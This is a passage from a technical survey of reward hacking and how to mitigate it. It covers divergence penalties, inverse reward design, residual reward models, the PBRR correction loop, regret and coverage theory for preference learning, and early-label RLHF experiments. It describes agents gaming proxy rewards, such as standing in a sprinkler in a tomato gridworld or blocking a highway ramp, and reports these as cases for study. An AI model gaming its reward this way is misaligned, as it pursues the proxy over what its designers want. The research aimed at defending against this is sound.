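State-based divergence is harder to compute, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to tell the agent's states and actions from those of the reference policy. It estimates how much more often the agent reaches a given state and takes a given action there than the reference policy does, and they subtract a penalty based on this estimate from the reward. They also prefer $\chi^2$ to KL divergence because it penalizes unfamiliar behaviour more heavily. If the agent does something 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio, about 6.9, while the $\chi^2$ penalty grows with the ratio itself.

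The table gives median true returns over five runs. Higher is better, and each penalty column shows the better of the KL and $\chi^2$ versions.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Action-based penalty | State-based penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | -2.28 | -57.38 | -1.29 | -1.15 | -0.93 |
| Pandemic | -12.26 | -29.57 | -12.20 | -10.24 | -2.65 |
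| Glucose (thousands) | -72.6 | -599.0 | -73.4 | -47.6 | -43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy in every task. State-based penalties prevented this and closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks. In the pandemic task, where the agent sets lockdown rules, they closed only about a fifth of the gap. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, and a real designer would have to choose the strength without seeing that reward.

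The method also depends on a good reference policy. In the version of the tomato gridworld that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, an agent should water nine tomatoes, but its proxy reward function also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The reference policy visits only three tomatoes. A divergence penalty discourages the agent from going to the sprinkler, but also from visiting the other six tomatoes, since both are departures from the reference policy. A large $\beta$ keeps the agent near a policy that misses most of the tomatoes, while a small $\beta$ lets it go to the sprinkler. Changing $\beta$ doesn't separate good departures from bad ones, so a better result requires changing the reward itself.

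*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* refines the penalty without removing this limit. Its method trains the agent against the worst reward function that still has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy. For a proxy scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the resulting penalty has strength $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\rho$, compared with $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ in the earlier method. The two are close at a correlation of 0.9 (0.48 and 0.44), but the new penalty is much stronger when the proxy is poor (3.2 and 0.95 at a correlation of 0.3). The new method achieved better worst-case returns in five environments, as expected since it optimizes the worst case, and its average returns were also higher over a wide range of correlations. But the correlation doesn't constrain the reward where the reference policy never goes, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad, and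 the agent still has no reason to try anything entirely new.

### Treating the proxy as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed an early way to correct the reward function itself without new labels. The method treats the proxy reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, given the environment the designer had in mind.

In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks about lava, and there is none in the training environment. A reward function that heavily penalizes lava would produce the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, so the designer's choice of proxy is no evidence that lava is safe.

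To formalize this, they assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\hat r \mid r) \propto \exp\big(c\; \mathbb{E}[\,r(\tau)\,]\big)$$

The expectation is over the trajectories that an agent trained on $\hat r$ would produce in that environment, and $c$ represents how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over true reward functions. One approximation can be interpreted as inferring a reward function as if the designer had supplied $c$ demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. The robot samples several reward functions from the distribution and plans for the worst of them, which leads it around the lava.

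In simple gridworlds, robots that planned this way avoided lava that they crossed when they took the proxy literally. The problem was much harder when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier not trained on lava. Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

Inverse reward design also assumes that the proxy works well in the environment it was written for. The method suits a robot that moves from a familiar setting to a new one, but in the traffic task the proxy, mean speed, already fails on the highway it was meant for. Inferring the designer's wishes from the behaviour it produces there would suggest that the designer wants the ramp blocked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to handling faulty rewards, and the remaining methods ask for further judgements.

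### Residual Reward Modeling

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the online loop but change what the network has to learn. The agent trains on

$$\hat r(s,a) = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a) + g(s,a)$$

where the proxy stays fixed and comparisons train only the correction term $g$. Their implementation is PEBBLE's loop with an ensemble of three correction networks in place of the reward models, fitted with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It skips PEBBLE's exploration phase because the proxy already gives the robot something to aim for.

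The form of $g$ reflects an assumption that the true reward is probably near the proxy. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the most probable reward function minimizes the preference loss plus a penalty on $g^2$. In practice, Cao and colleagues replace that penalty with a tanh function that keeps $g$ between -1 and 1, and scale the proxy to a standard deviation of 1. The correction can therefore change the gap between two steps by at most 2. If the proxy scores a bad step 5 standard deviations above a good one, $g$ can only reduce the gap to 3, so the bad step still scores higher. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the tanh limit in the version of RRM that they use as a baseline.

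Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of proxy: hand-written formulas, code written by GPT-5, and rewards inferred from demonstrations. They report that all three significantly outperformed plain PEBBLE on six simulated tasks with direct access to the robot's state and two with camera images. The correction clearly contributed, since on the two tasks where they tested this, agents trained on the proxies alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while RRM reached 100%. Keeping the proxy separate also helped. On a button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward network learned from demonstrations stalled at 20% success, but adding a correction to the same reward reached 100%.

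RRM also needed fewer labels. The standard schedule on the manipulation tasks is 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps. With only 5 comparisons per round, or a round only every 20,000 steps, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while RRM's stayed at 85% or more with hand-written or GPT-5 proxies. RRM was also more tolerant of wrong labels in a test on the button task, which used another base algorithm, MRN. With 10% of labels wrong, MRN succeeded 16% of the time alone and 99% of the time with a hand-written proxy. With 15% wrong, the success rates were 2% and 46%.

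RRM reached 100% on the button task even when the proxy's sign was reversed. The correction network receives the proxy's value as an input, so it can learn that low values go with preferred behaviour.

Most of these labels were synthetic, but in one test five volunteers made 400 comparisons on a window-opening task. RRM learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. The volunteers saw each clip's cumulative reward on screen as a rough guide, so their choices were not independent of a computed score. The researchers also transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm. After 800,000 training steps, RRM succeeded in 95% of attempts at picking up a block and moving it to a target, and PEBBLE succeeded in none. For pushing a block, RRM succeeded in 95% of attempts and PEBBLE in 90%.

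These proxies were incomplete, but most pointed the robot towards the task, typically by rewarding it for moving its hand towards the object. A proxy that invites hacking can keep the behaviour RRM needs to learn about out of the comparisons. In the tomato gridworld, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the first policy headed straight for the sprinkler. All the comparisons were therefore between trips to the sprinkler, and the labels favoured trips that passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward along that route, so the next policy went the same way, and the tomatoes in the top half of the grid never appeared in a comparison. The reversed proxy did not cause this problem on the button task, perhaps because the robot's behaviour there was still varied enough for the labels to be informative.

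### The PBRR loop

PBRR learns a correction of the same kind, but always compares the current policy with the reference policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward function, which in the first round is the proxy itself.
2. Run that policy for $k$ episodes and the reference policy for another $k$.
3. Ask for a preference on every pair with one trajectory from each policy, which gives $k^2$ comparisons.
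4. Add these to all earlier comparisons and fit a new correction term from scratch.

In the gridworld, the first comparisons are therefore between a trip to the sprinkler and an episode of watering three tomatoes. With RRM, both sides of the comparison contain the sprinkler error, so the error can't be detected from the label.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set $k$ to 19 in the gridworld and traffic tasks, 39 in the glucose task and 79 in the pandemic task, which gives 361, 1,521 and 6,241 synthetic labels per round. Because a round of traffic comparisons uses only 38 trajectories, each in 19 pairs, its 361 labels contain much less information than 361 comparisons between unrelated trajectories would. Each label usually covers a whole episode, but the researchers split each 5,760-step glucose episode into three parts.

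The full algorithm can also switch to comparing two other policies when that would be much more informative. The algorithm's regret guarantee requires this option, but it is impractical in large tasks, and the experiments leave it out.

### Two ways to correct a wrong ranking

Suppose the proxy gives a bad trajectory a total of 10 and a good one a total of 6, and the label marks the good one as preferred. The Bradley–Terry model gives that label a probability of $\sigma(6-10) = 0.018$, so the loss is 4.02. The correction has to reverse the ranking, which it could do by raising the good trajectory's total, lowering the bad one's, or both. The ordinary preference loss is the same for any combination that produces the same difference between the totals.

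PBRR's loss breaks the tie. It first splits the comparisons into two groups. $\mathcal{D}^+$ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranks in the same order as the label, and $\mathcal{D}^-$ contains the rest. The split always uses the original proxy, so a pair never changes groups as $g$ improves. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r_{\text{proxy}} + g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^-} g(\tau_{\text{win}})^2$$

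Here $g(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of the correction over a trajectory $\tau$, and $\tau_{\text{win}}$ is the trajectory labelled as preferred. The first part is the ordinary preference loss. The second discourages any correction to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. The third discourages corrections to the winner of a misranked pair, but not to the loser.

In the example, the proxy disagrees with the label, so the pair belongs to $\mathcal{D}^-$. The preference loss pushes $g$ up on the good trajectory and down on the bad one with equal force. The second part of the loss does not apply to this pair. The third part starts at zero and penalizes any increase in $g$ on the good trajectory. The table compares three corrections that each put the good trajectory 2 points ahead, assuming a weight $\lambda_2$ of 1 and no other misranked pairs.

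| Correction | $g$ on good | $g$ on bad | New totals (good, bad) | Preference loss | Third part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the good trajectory | +6 | 0 | 12, 10 | 0.13 | 36 |
| Split the difference | +3 | -3 | 9, 7 | 0.13 | 9 |
| Lower the bad trajectory | 0 | -6 | 6, 4 | 0.13 | 0 |

Lowering the bad trajectory's reward adds by far the smallest penalty. At this weight, $g$ on the good trajectory would settle below 0.5, because at 0.5 the penalty pushes it down with a slope of 1, while the preference loss pushes it up with a slope that is always less than 1.

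The choice affects what the agent does next. Suppose a third, unseen trajectory has a proxy total of 8 and is truly the best of the three. If the correction raises the good trajectory to 12, or splits the difference and raises it to 9, the next policy will copy the good trajectory. If the correction instead lowers the bad trajectory to 4, the highest remaining total is 8, and the next policy will try the unseen trajectory. The next comparison then favours that trajectory over the good one. The original proxy also ranks it higher, 8 to 6, so the pair goes into $\mathcal{D}^+$, and the second part of the loss keeps both corrections near zero.

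Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this can save many labels. In their example, the agent chooses once among $n$ actions. The proxy ranks a bad action first and the best action second, and the reference policy takes an action that is better than the bad one. PBRR finds the best action after one comparison. With the same update rule but randomly chosen pairs, only a pair that includes the bad action can help, and drawing one takes $n/2$ comparisons on average, or 50 for 100 actions. The example is built to suit PBRR, so it doesn't show that such large savings are typical.

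In the gridworld, early labels usually favour the reference policy, because watering three tomatoes is better than standing in the sprinkler. The ordinary loss therefore raises the reward for the reference policy's route. The agent learns to follow that route and stops exploring, so it never finds the tomatoes on the right-hand side of the grid. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran PBRR with the ordinary loss, its returns were lower and less stable in all four environments.

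The evidence for each extra part on its own is more mixed. Removing just one hurt performance only in the pandemic task, where the part for correctly ranked pairs mattered more, and in the glucose task, where the part for misranked pairs mattered more. In the other two tasks, either part was enough. Both parts penalize only the total correction over a trajectory, so large positive and negative corrections to individual steps can cancel out.

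### When the proxy is over-optimistic

Lowering the reward of the less preferred behaviour is the right repair if the proxy's mistake is to score bad behaviour too highly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy overly optimistic if it never gives a transition less than its true reward. They argue that errors of this kind cause most known examples of reward hacking, such as a racing agent that circles through checkpoints for points and never finishes. A designer may introduce these errors by underestimating how small rewards add up, or by failing to foresee a bug that the agent can exploit.

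Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a theoretical reason to worry most about overrated behaviour. They study policy-gradient training in a simplified model of a language model, with one prompt and a fixed set of possible outputs. When the outputs' features do not overlap, the score that determines an output's probability grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]\big)$$

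which is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. An error therefore matters only if it involves an output that the policy is reasonably likely to produce and changes whether that output attracts probability.

They class reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial on this basis. Both kinds of harmful error overrate a poor output. If the proxy ranks it above the best output, training can end in reward hacking. If the proxy gives it a middling reward, the policy may get stuck on it for a long time before moving on. Underrating an output is usually benign, because an output that scores below average does not gain probability anyway. But if the proxy underrates the best output, the policy fails to learn it.

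Underrating a mediocre output can even help the policy learn the best one. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of -1. The average reward is -0.44, so the mediocre output's score initially grows about 26 times as fast as the best one's. The policy may concentrate on the mediocre output and take a very long time to leave it. If the proxy also gives the mediocre output a reward of -1, only the best output is above average, and the policy moves towards it directly.

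Shang and colleagues also tested whether this classification helps in practice. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured how well a reward model's ranking accuracy predicted the language model's improvement. Ignoring errors classified as probably harmless under the theory usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4, so the classification explains only part of what makes a reward model good. The theory covers only single responses, while PBRR is designed for long episodes.

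The exception for the best output is also where PBRR can fail. The example with totals of 10, 6 and 8 shows this if we add a fourth trajectory that is truly the best but has a proxy total of only 5. After the first correction, the agent moves to the trajectory with 8. This trajectory is labelled as better than the reference policy's, which has 6, and the proxy already ranks the two in that order, so the loss leads to no further change. PBRR has beaten the reference policy, but it never tries the best trajectory. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of this failure themselves.

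To reduce the dependence on optimism, the method gradually reduces the weights on the two extra parts of the loss. Both weights equal $10/|\mathcal{D}^+|$, where $\mathcal{D}^+$ is the set of pairs the original proxy ranks correctly, so they fall from 1 with 10 such pairs to 0.01 with 1,000. As the weights fall, labels can raise the reward for underrated behaviour as well as lower it for overrated behaviour. This helps only with behaviour that appears in the comparisons, so it would not help with the fourth trajectory. The weights would also stay high if the proxy kept disagreeing with nearly every label, even though such a proxy deserves the least trust.

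In tests, PBRR worked on several proxies that underrated good behaviour. In the gridworld, the researchers penalized visits to three of the nine tomatoes, and PBRR still came close to the best possible return, though it needed more labels. In the traffic task, they removed the reward for speed, and one round of comparisons repaired the proxy. A similar test in the pandemic task is less informative because it made the penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller. This change can only raise the proxy's scores, so the proxy still counts as overly optimistic under the formal definition.

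Replacing PBRR's reference policy with a randomly initialized one left its performance largely unchanged. Even random behaviour can be better than that of a policy that hacks the proxy reward, and the preference label then shows which behaviour should receive less reward.

The proxy matters more. PBRR did not come close to the best return in the gridworld when it started from a random neural network instead of a hand-written reward. RRM did well with random proxy values on the button task, where the ordinary loss let it learn a new reward. PBRR's loss discourages changes to the proxy wherever the proxy agrees with a label, and a random proxy agrees with many labels by chance. When a designer has no informative proxy, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest learning the reward from scratch with a method such as online RLHF.

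## What theory says about collecting preferences during training

Online RLHF, RRM and PBRR all need people to keep labelling while the policy trains, which is less convenient than collecting one dataset at the start. Theorists have studied when a fixed dataset is enough and how fast an agent can learn if it chooses its comparisons while it trains. Most of their proofs concern simplified problems, and the regret bounds for PBRR don't apply to the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran on the benchmarks.

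### Coverage

A fixed dataset supports learning a good policy only if it contains behaviour like that policy's, a property researchers call coverage. Suppose every labelled episode in the tomato gridworld comes from the reference policy, which visits three of the nine tomatoes. Reward functions that fit those labels equally well can disagree completely about the other six, and more labels on the same policy's episodes won't resolve the disagreement.

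Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure coverage with a ratio of probabilities:

$$C_{\text{tr}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

Here $d^{\pi}(\tau)$ is the probability that the target policy $\pi$, the one the learner hopes to match, produces trajectory $\tau$. $\mu(\tau)$ is the probability of drawing $\tau$ when collecting the data. If the target policy produces some trajectory 20% of the time and data collection draws that trajectory 1% of the time, $C_{\text{tr}}$ is at least 20. If data collection can never draw it, $C_{\text{tr}}$ is infinite.

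Their algorithm is designed to be cautious. It fits a reward function to the labels, keeps every other reward function that explains them almost as well, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case score across this set. A policy's score is its reward minus that of a reference, usually the behaviour in the dataset, because comparisons can only determine differences in reward. An unfamiliar trajectory may get a high reward under one function in the set, but it will get a low reward under another, so the algorithm does not favour policies that produce it.

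With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the target policy's return after roughly

$$N \approx \frac{C^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons, where $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the set of candidate reward functions. $C$ is a finer measure of coverage. For each candidate, take its error about the target policy's lead over the reference and divide by its typical error on pairs like those in the dataset. $C$ is the largest such ratio. If the reference is the dataset's own behaviour, $C$ never exceeds the square root of $C_{\text{tr}}$, and it can be much smaller when the reward depends on only a few features, since labels on some trajectories are then informative about others.

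The factor $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible gaps in return. It is about 5 if returns differ by at most 1, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. Large gaps are hard to estimate because people almost always pick the better trajectory. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they pick it 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6, and it takes many labels to tell those rates apart.

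A dataset can cover individual steps well but whole trajectories poorly. If every step is twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, a 10-step trajectory can be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons must grow with this trajectory-level ratio. They also prove that some datasets with good step-level coverage leave an error that no number of labels can remove. The difficulty comes from labelling whole trajectories, and an agent that saw a reward at every step would not face it. Long episodes are therefore hard for fixed datasets, although a simple reward structure can make the problem much easier than these worst cases.

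### New samples without new labels

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model needs weaker coverage from the preference data if it trains on its own samples. They use "online" in Lambert's sense, meaning that the language model generates new responses during training but the reward model is fitted to a fixed set of preferences. They compare this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the fixed preferences without a separate reward model or new samples.

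They show how DPO can fail in an example with three possible responses, of which the reference model only produces two. DPO's policy implies a reward for each response. Suppose this reward is only 0.01 too low for each of the two responses the reference model produces. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, each then gets $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of the probability it should have. The other 10% goes to the third response, which never appears in the data. The reference model gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence and the loss under the penalized objective are both infinite.

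An RL method that computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples would penalize the third response as soon as the policy produced it. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. The data therefore need to cover only the policies within that distance, while DPO needs data that cover every possible policy. In both cases the loss is at most proportional to the coverage ratio times the square root of the reward model's mean squared error on the data. The ratio for nearby policies is never larger than the ratio for all policies and can be much smaller.

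The bound on the ratio can still be very large, because a small average divergence allows a large change in a rare response. With a KL divergence of 0.1, the bound for a response that the new policy gives 1% of the time is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The result also depends on keeping the reward model's scores bounded, which developers usually do by clipping or normalizing them. It may help explain why online training often beats offline training in experiments with language models, but it supports only drawing new samples, which need not be labelled. Labelling them has the further benefit of extending the dataset to whatever the policy has started doing.

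### Choosing comparisons that rule policies out

How much an agent gains from new labels depends on which comparisons it requests. Theorists usually measure this by cumulative regret, the total return lost over all rounds of learning against always using the best policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build their analysis on Dueling RL, an algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues with a proven bound on this loss. As they restate it, the algorithm assumes that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights. Each round has four steps:

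1. Estimate the weights from all the labels so far.
2. Find the policies that could still be the best. A policy drops out once some rival's estimated lead over it exceeds the margin of error for that pair.
3. Among the remaining policies, choose the two whose difference in expected features is most uncertain.
4. Run both policies and ask for a preference between their trajectories.

The uncertainty about a pair of policies is

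$$f(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \lVert \phi(\pi_1)-\phi(\pi_2)\rVert_{V_t^{-1}}$$

where $\phi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected feature vector and the matrix $V_t$ accumulates the feature differences that people have already compared. Multiplying $f$ by a confidence width $\gamma_t$ gives the margin of error in step 2. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, each action has its own feature, and $V_t$ starts as the identity matrix. Two actions that have never appeared in a comparison have an uncertainty of $\sqrt{2} = 1.41$. After $n$ direct comparisons it falls to $\sqrt{2/(1+2n)}$, which is 0.28 for $n = 12$.

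Step 2 addresses a weakness in the 2017 query rule, which can keep selecting queries about behaviour that no longer matters. In Dueling RL, the algorithm removes a clearly poor policy from the set and stops collecting labels on it.

Cumulative regret then grows with the square root of the number of rounds $T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many rounds, total regret is about 10 times as large, and average regret per round falls to about a tenth. Regret grows this slowly because each round's regret is at most a multiple of the uncertainty about the chosen pair. Each comparison reduces uncertainty in one direction of the feature space, and with $d$ features there are only $d$ independent directions.

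With a large neural network, it is impossible to list every policy that could still be best. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Cen and colleagues, *value-incentivized preference optimization* (VPO), that explores deliberately without such a list. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, VPO favours those under which some policy would do much better than a fixed calibration policy. The agent then tries behaviour that might be excellent, and the next labels show whether it is.

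VPO's regret also grows with $\sqrt{T}$, but the bound includes a factor of $\exp(2r_{\max} + r_{\max}/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ limits the size of the rewards. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is $e^{12}$, or about 163,000. A refinement by Li and Yan calibrates against the current policy instead. For a simple choice among separate actions, this removes the exponential factor, but regret grows faster, as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is $T^{2/3}$ when $\beta = 1$.

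### When greedy sampling is enough

Recent results suggest that a KL penalty toward the reference policy can replace deliberate exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a greedy algorithm, which treats its current estimate as correct and adds no bonus for uncertainty. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, collects a preference between them, refits the reward function and computes the best policy under the KL penalty.

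That policy has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps each response's probability between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. With $\beta = 1$, even the lowest-scoring response keeps at least about 37% of its original probability. The policy therefore keeps sampling responses that the reward estimate wrongly scores low. Without the penalty, the best policy under a wrong estimate could choose one response every time, and training would never collect the evidence needed to correct the estimate.

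Wu and colleagues prove that regret then grows only with the logarithm of $T$, both for the Bradley–Terry model and for general preferences that need not come from a reward function. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by about 32 but only doubles $\log T$. In their simulations, greedy sampling did about as well as algorithms with explicit exploration.

The proof requires that the set of candidate models includes the true one, and it covers only single responses. The bound also contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ but about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, so the guarantee is much weaker when the penalty is small. The bound measures regret against the best policy under the penalized objective, which balances reward against staying near the reference. An agent that matches this policy may still fall well short of the highest reward.

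*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* uses a different measure, the reward lost by always taking the response that the learned reward function ranks first. Under this measure, greedy online RLHF has bounded regret, so the total reward lost stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues. The proof again requires the set of candidate reward functions to include the true one. The set must also be compact, and under every candidate the best response must beat all others by at least a fixed margin.

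Because of the margin, a reward function with the wrong favourite also predicts the labels noticeably worse, so the chance of still having the wrong favourite falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. If that chance were at most $0.99^t$ after $t$ rounds, for example, the expected number of mistakes over all future rounds would be at most 100. But many prompts have two almost equally good answers, and the proof doesn't cover them.

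These papers don't show that online labels are necessary. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* shows that error also falls exponentially with fixed comparisons between responses from the reference policy, so the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Fixed comparisons can suffice because the penalized policy can only reweight responses that the reference policy already gives, so a large enough sample from the reference policy covers every response the penalized policy might give. But that sample may be impractically large. If the reference policy gives the best response once in a million attempts, a fixed dataset may need millions of comparisons to include it, whereas an online policy that begins to favour it will soon produce it more often.

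### PBRR's regret bound

PBRR also compares the current policy with the reference policy, but it has no divergence penalty and works on long episodes, so the greedy results don't apply to it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound for a variant that can switch to Dueling RL. The variant compares PBRR's usual pair only while both policies could still be the best and no other pair is at least $C_1$ times as uncertain, where $C_1 \ge 1$ is a tolerance. Otherwise it compares the most uncertain pair. In the one-step example above, with $C_1 = 5$, it would switch after 12 comparisons of the same two actions if another pair had never been tried.

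The regret of this variant is at most $C_1$ times the Dueling RL bound, so its bound also grows with $\sqrt{T}$. The theorem assumes that returns are linear in known features, that the features and weights have known bounds on their size, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the algorithm is given the environment's transition probabilities. A second theorem drops the last assumption for environments with finitely many states and actions, but its regret bound has extra terms that grow with the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length.

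Neither bound depends on the quality of the proxy, and once the labels rule out the reference policy as a possible best policy, the variant chooses its comparisons exactly as Dueling RL does. The theorems therefore show that PBRR's choice of comparisons makes the worst case worse by at most a constant factor, but they provide no evidence that starting from a proxy reduces the number of labels needed.

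Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the first theorem on three randomly generated decision problems, each with 6 states, 3 actions and 4 steps per episode. These are small enough to list all 729 deterministic policies. Each proxy added a bonus to three state–action pairs, which put its best policy between the 12th and 19th percentiles of true return. The reference policy was at the 40th percentile. They ran 20 seeds of 50,000 rounds for each problem at tolerances of 1, 2 and 5.

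They could not use the confidence width from the theorem because it was too large. The formula gives a width of roughly 16,000 by the end of a run, although no two policies can differ by more than 12 in true return. At that width, the algorithm would need more than a million comparisons to rule out even one policy, which was not feasible. They therefore scaled the width down to a thousandth of its theoretical value, the smallest setting they tried that kept the best policy in the set at least 99% of the time on separate seeds.

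With the smaller width, regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{t}$ over the second half of training in every configuration. The proof's central inequality held in every round of every run, and the algorithm never ruled out the best policy. These results are good evidence that the mechanism works as the proof describes. But the guarantee requires the full width, which is useless in practice even for a problem with 18 state–action pairs.

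The benchmark version leaves out the fallback, which corresponds to $C_1 = 0$. The regret bounds don't cover this version, and it could not satisfy them in general. This kind of regret averages the losses of the two policies being compared. If the reference policy earns 10 points less than the best policy, running it every round adds at least 5 points of regret per round, so regret grows in proportion to $T$. The analysis by Wu and colleagues avoids this problem by counting only the learned policy's losses, which is also closer to the benchmarks' measure, the trained policy's return.

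### One good case and one bad case

In the one-step example from the previous section, PBRR's first label lowers the reward of the action that the proxy ranks highest, so the best of the 100 actions then ranks highest. Randomly drawn pairs take 50 draws on average to include that overrated action. Correcting the ranking can take even longer, because the overrated action stays ranked highest if it is preferred in the comparison.

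The proof assumes error-free labels. If the reference policy's action were truly better than the action the proxy ranks highest by only one point, the label would be wrong 27% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and PBRR would then need at least one more round. The comparison method is also weak, because it uses neither the current policy nor the uncertainty about each pair.

The companion example is a one-step version of the failure described in the previous section. The proxy underrates the best action, so PBRR settles on another action that is better than the reference policy's, and every later round repeats the same comparison. With $C_1 \ge 1$, this repetition would eventually make some other pair uncertain enough by comparison to trigger the fallback, and PBRR would then get to try the best action. A KL penalty would help only if the reference policy sometimes took the best action,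 but here it always takes the same inferior one.

### The guarantee against the reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the version with $C_1 = 0$. Suppose PBRR compares its policy with the reference policy, refits the correction, and finds that the same policy is still optimal under the repaired reward. Then that policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's:

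$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r_t}) \ge J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \pi^*_{\hat r_t} = \pi^*_{\hat r_{t-1}}$$

The proof assumes that people judge a trajectory by its own regret, meaning the expected return that its actions gave up compared with the best action in each state. Bad luck therefore doesn't count against a trajectory. If a policy is optimal under the repaired reward, all its trajectories have zero regret under that reward, so they rank at least as high as every trajectory from the reference policy. The repaired reward agrees with all the labels, and the labels reflect true regret, so the true ranking must be the same. The policy's average true return is then at least as high as the reference policy's, so the policy is not reward hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires a lower true return.

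This argument assumes error-free labels and a comparison for every pair of trajectories that the two policies could produce. It also assumes that the repaired reward reproduces every label and that the weights on the extra terms in PBRR's loss fall to zero over time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count the benchmark version as covered, and it matches the assumptions about $C_1$ and the falling weights. But its labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, which makes random errors and uses return instead of regret, and its 19 to 79 episodes per policy can't include every possible trajectory. The guarantee is therefore only a rough guide to those experiments. It also doesn't ensure that the policy ever stops changing, and in the companion example the policy settles on an action that is better than the reference policy's but not the best.

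## Experiments that stop feedback early or retrain from the learned reward

Theory gives reasons to keep collecting labels while a policy trains, but mostly for problems far simpler than an Atari game. The most direct experimental evidence comes from stopping the labels early, or from training a new agent on the reward model kept from a finished run.

### Collecting every label at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their method that collected all its labels at the beginning of training instead of querying online. On the robotics tasks, both this version and the standard one used 700 synthetic labels. On Atari, the standard version used 5,500 and the early-label version apparently used 5,000, a difference too small to explain much. Christiano and colleagues averaged results over five runs per robotics task and three per Atari game.

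The early-label version performed poorly, sometimes in strange ways. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. A Pong score is the difference between the two sides' points, with a maximum of 21, so an agent that neither scores nor concedes gets 0. That is much better than an untrained agent, which loses nearly every point, but the standard method, with labels throughout training, came close to ordinary RL on this game.

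The cause is a change in the states the policy visits. An untrained Pong agent misses the ball most of the time, so its clips probably show many lost points and few won points. A reward model trained on those clips can learn that losing a point is bad, but it has little evidence about winning one. Christiano and colleagues describe the result as a reward model that captures only part of the true reward. The policy then maximizes that part, with no new labels to reveal what is missing.

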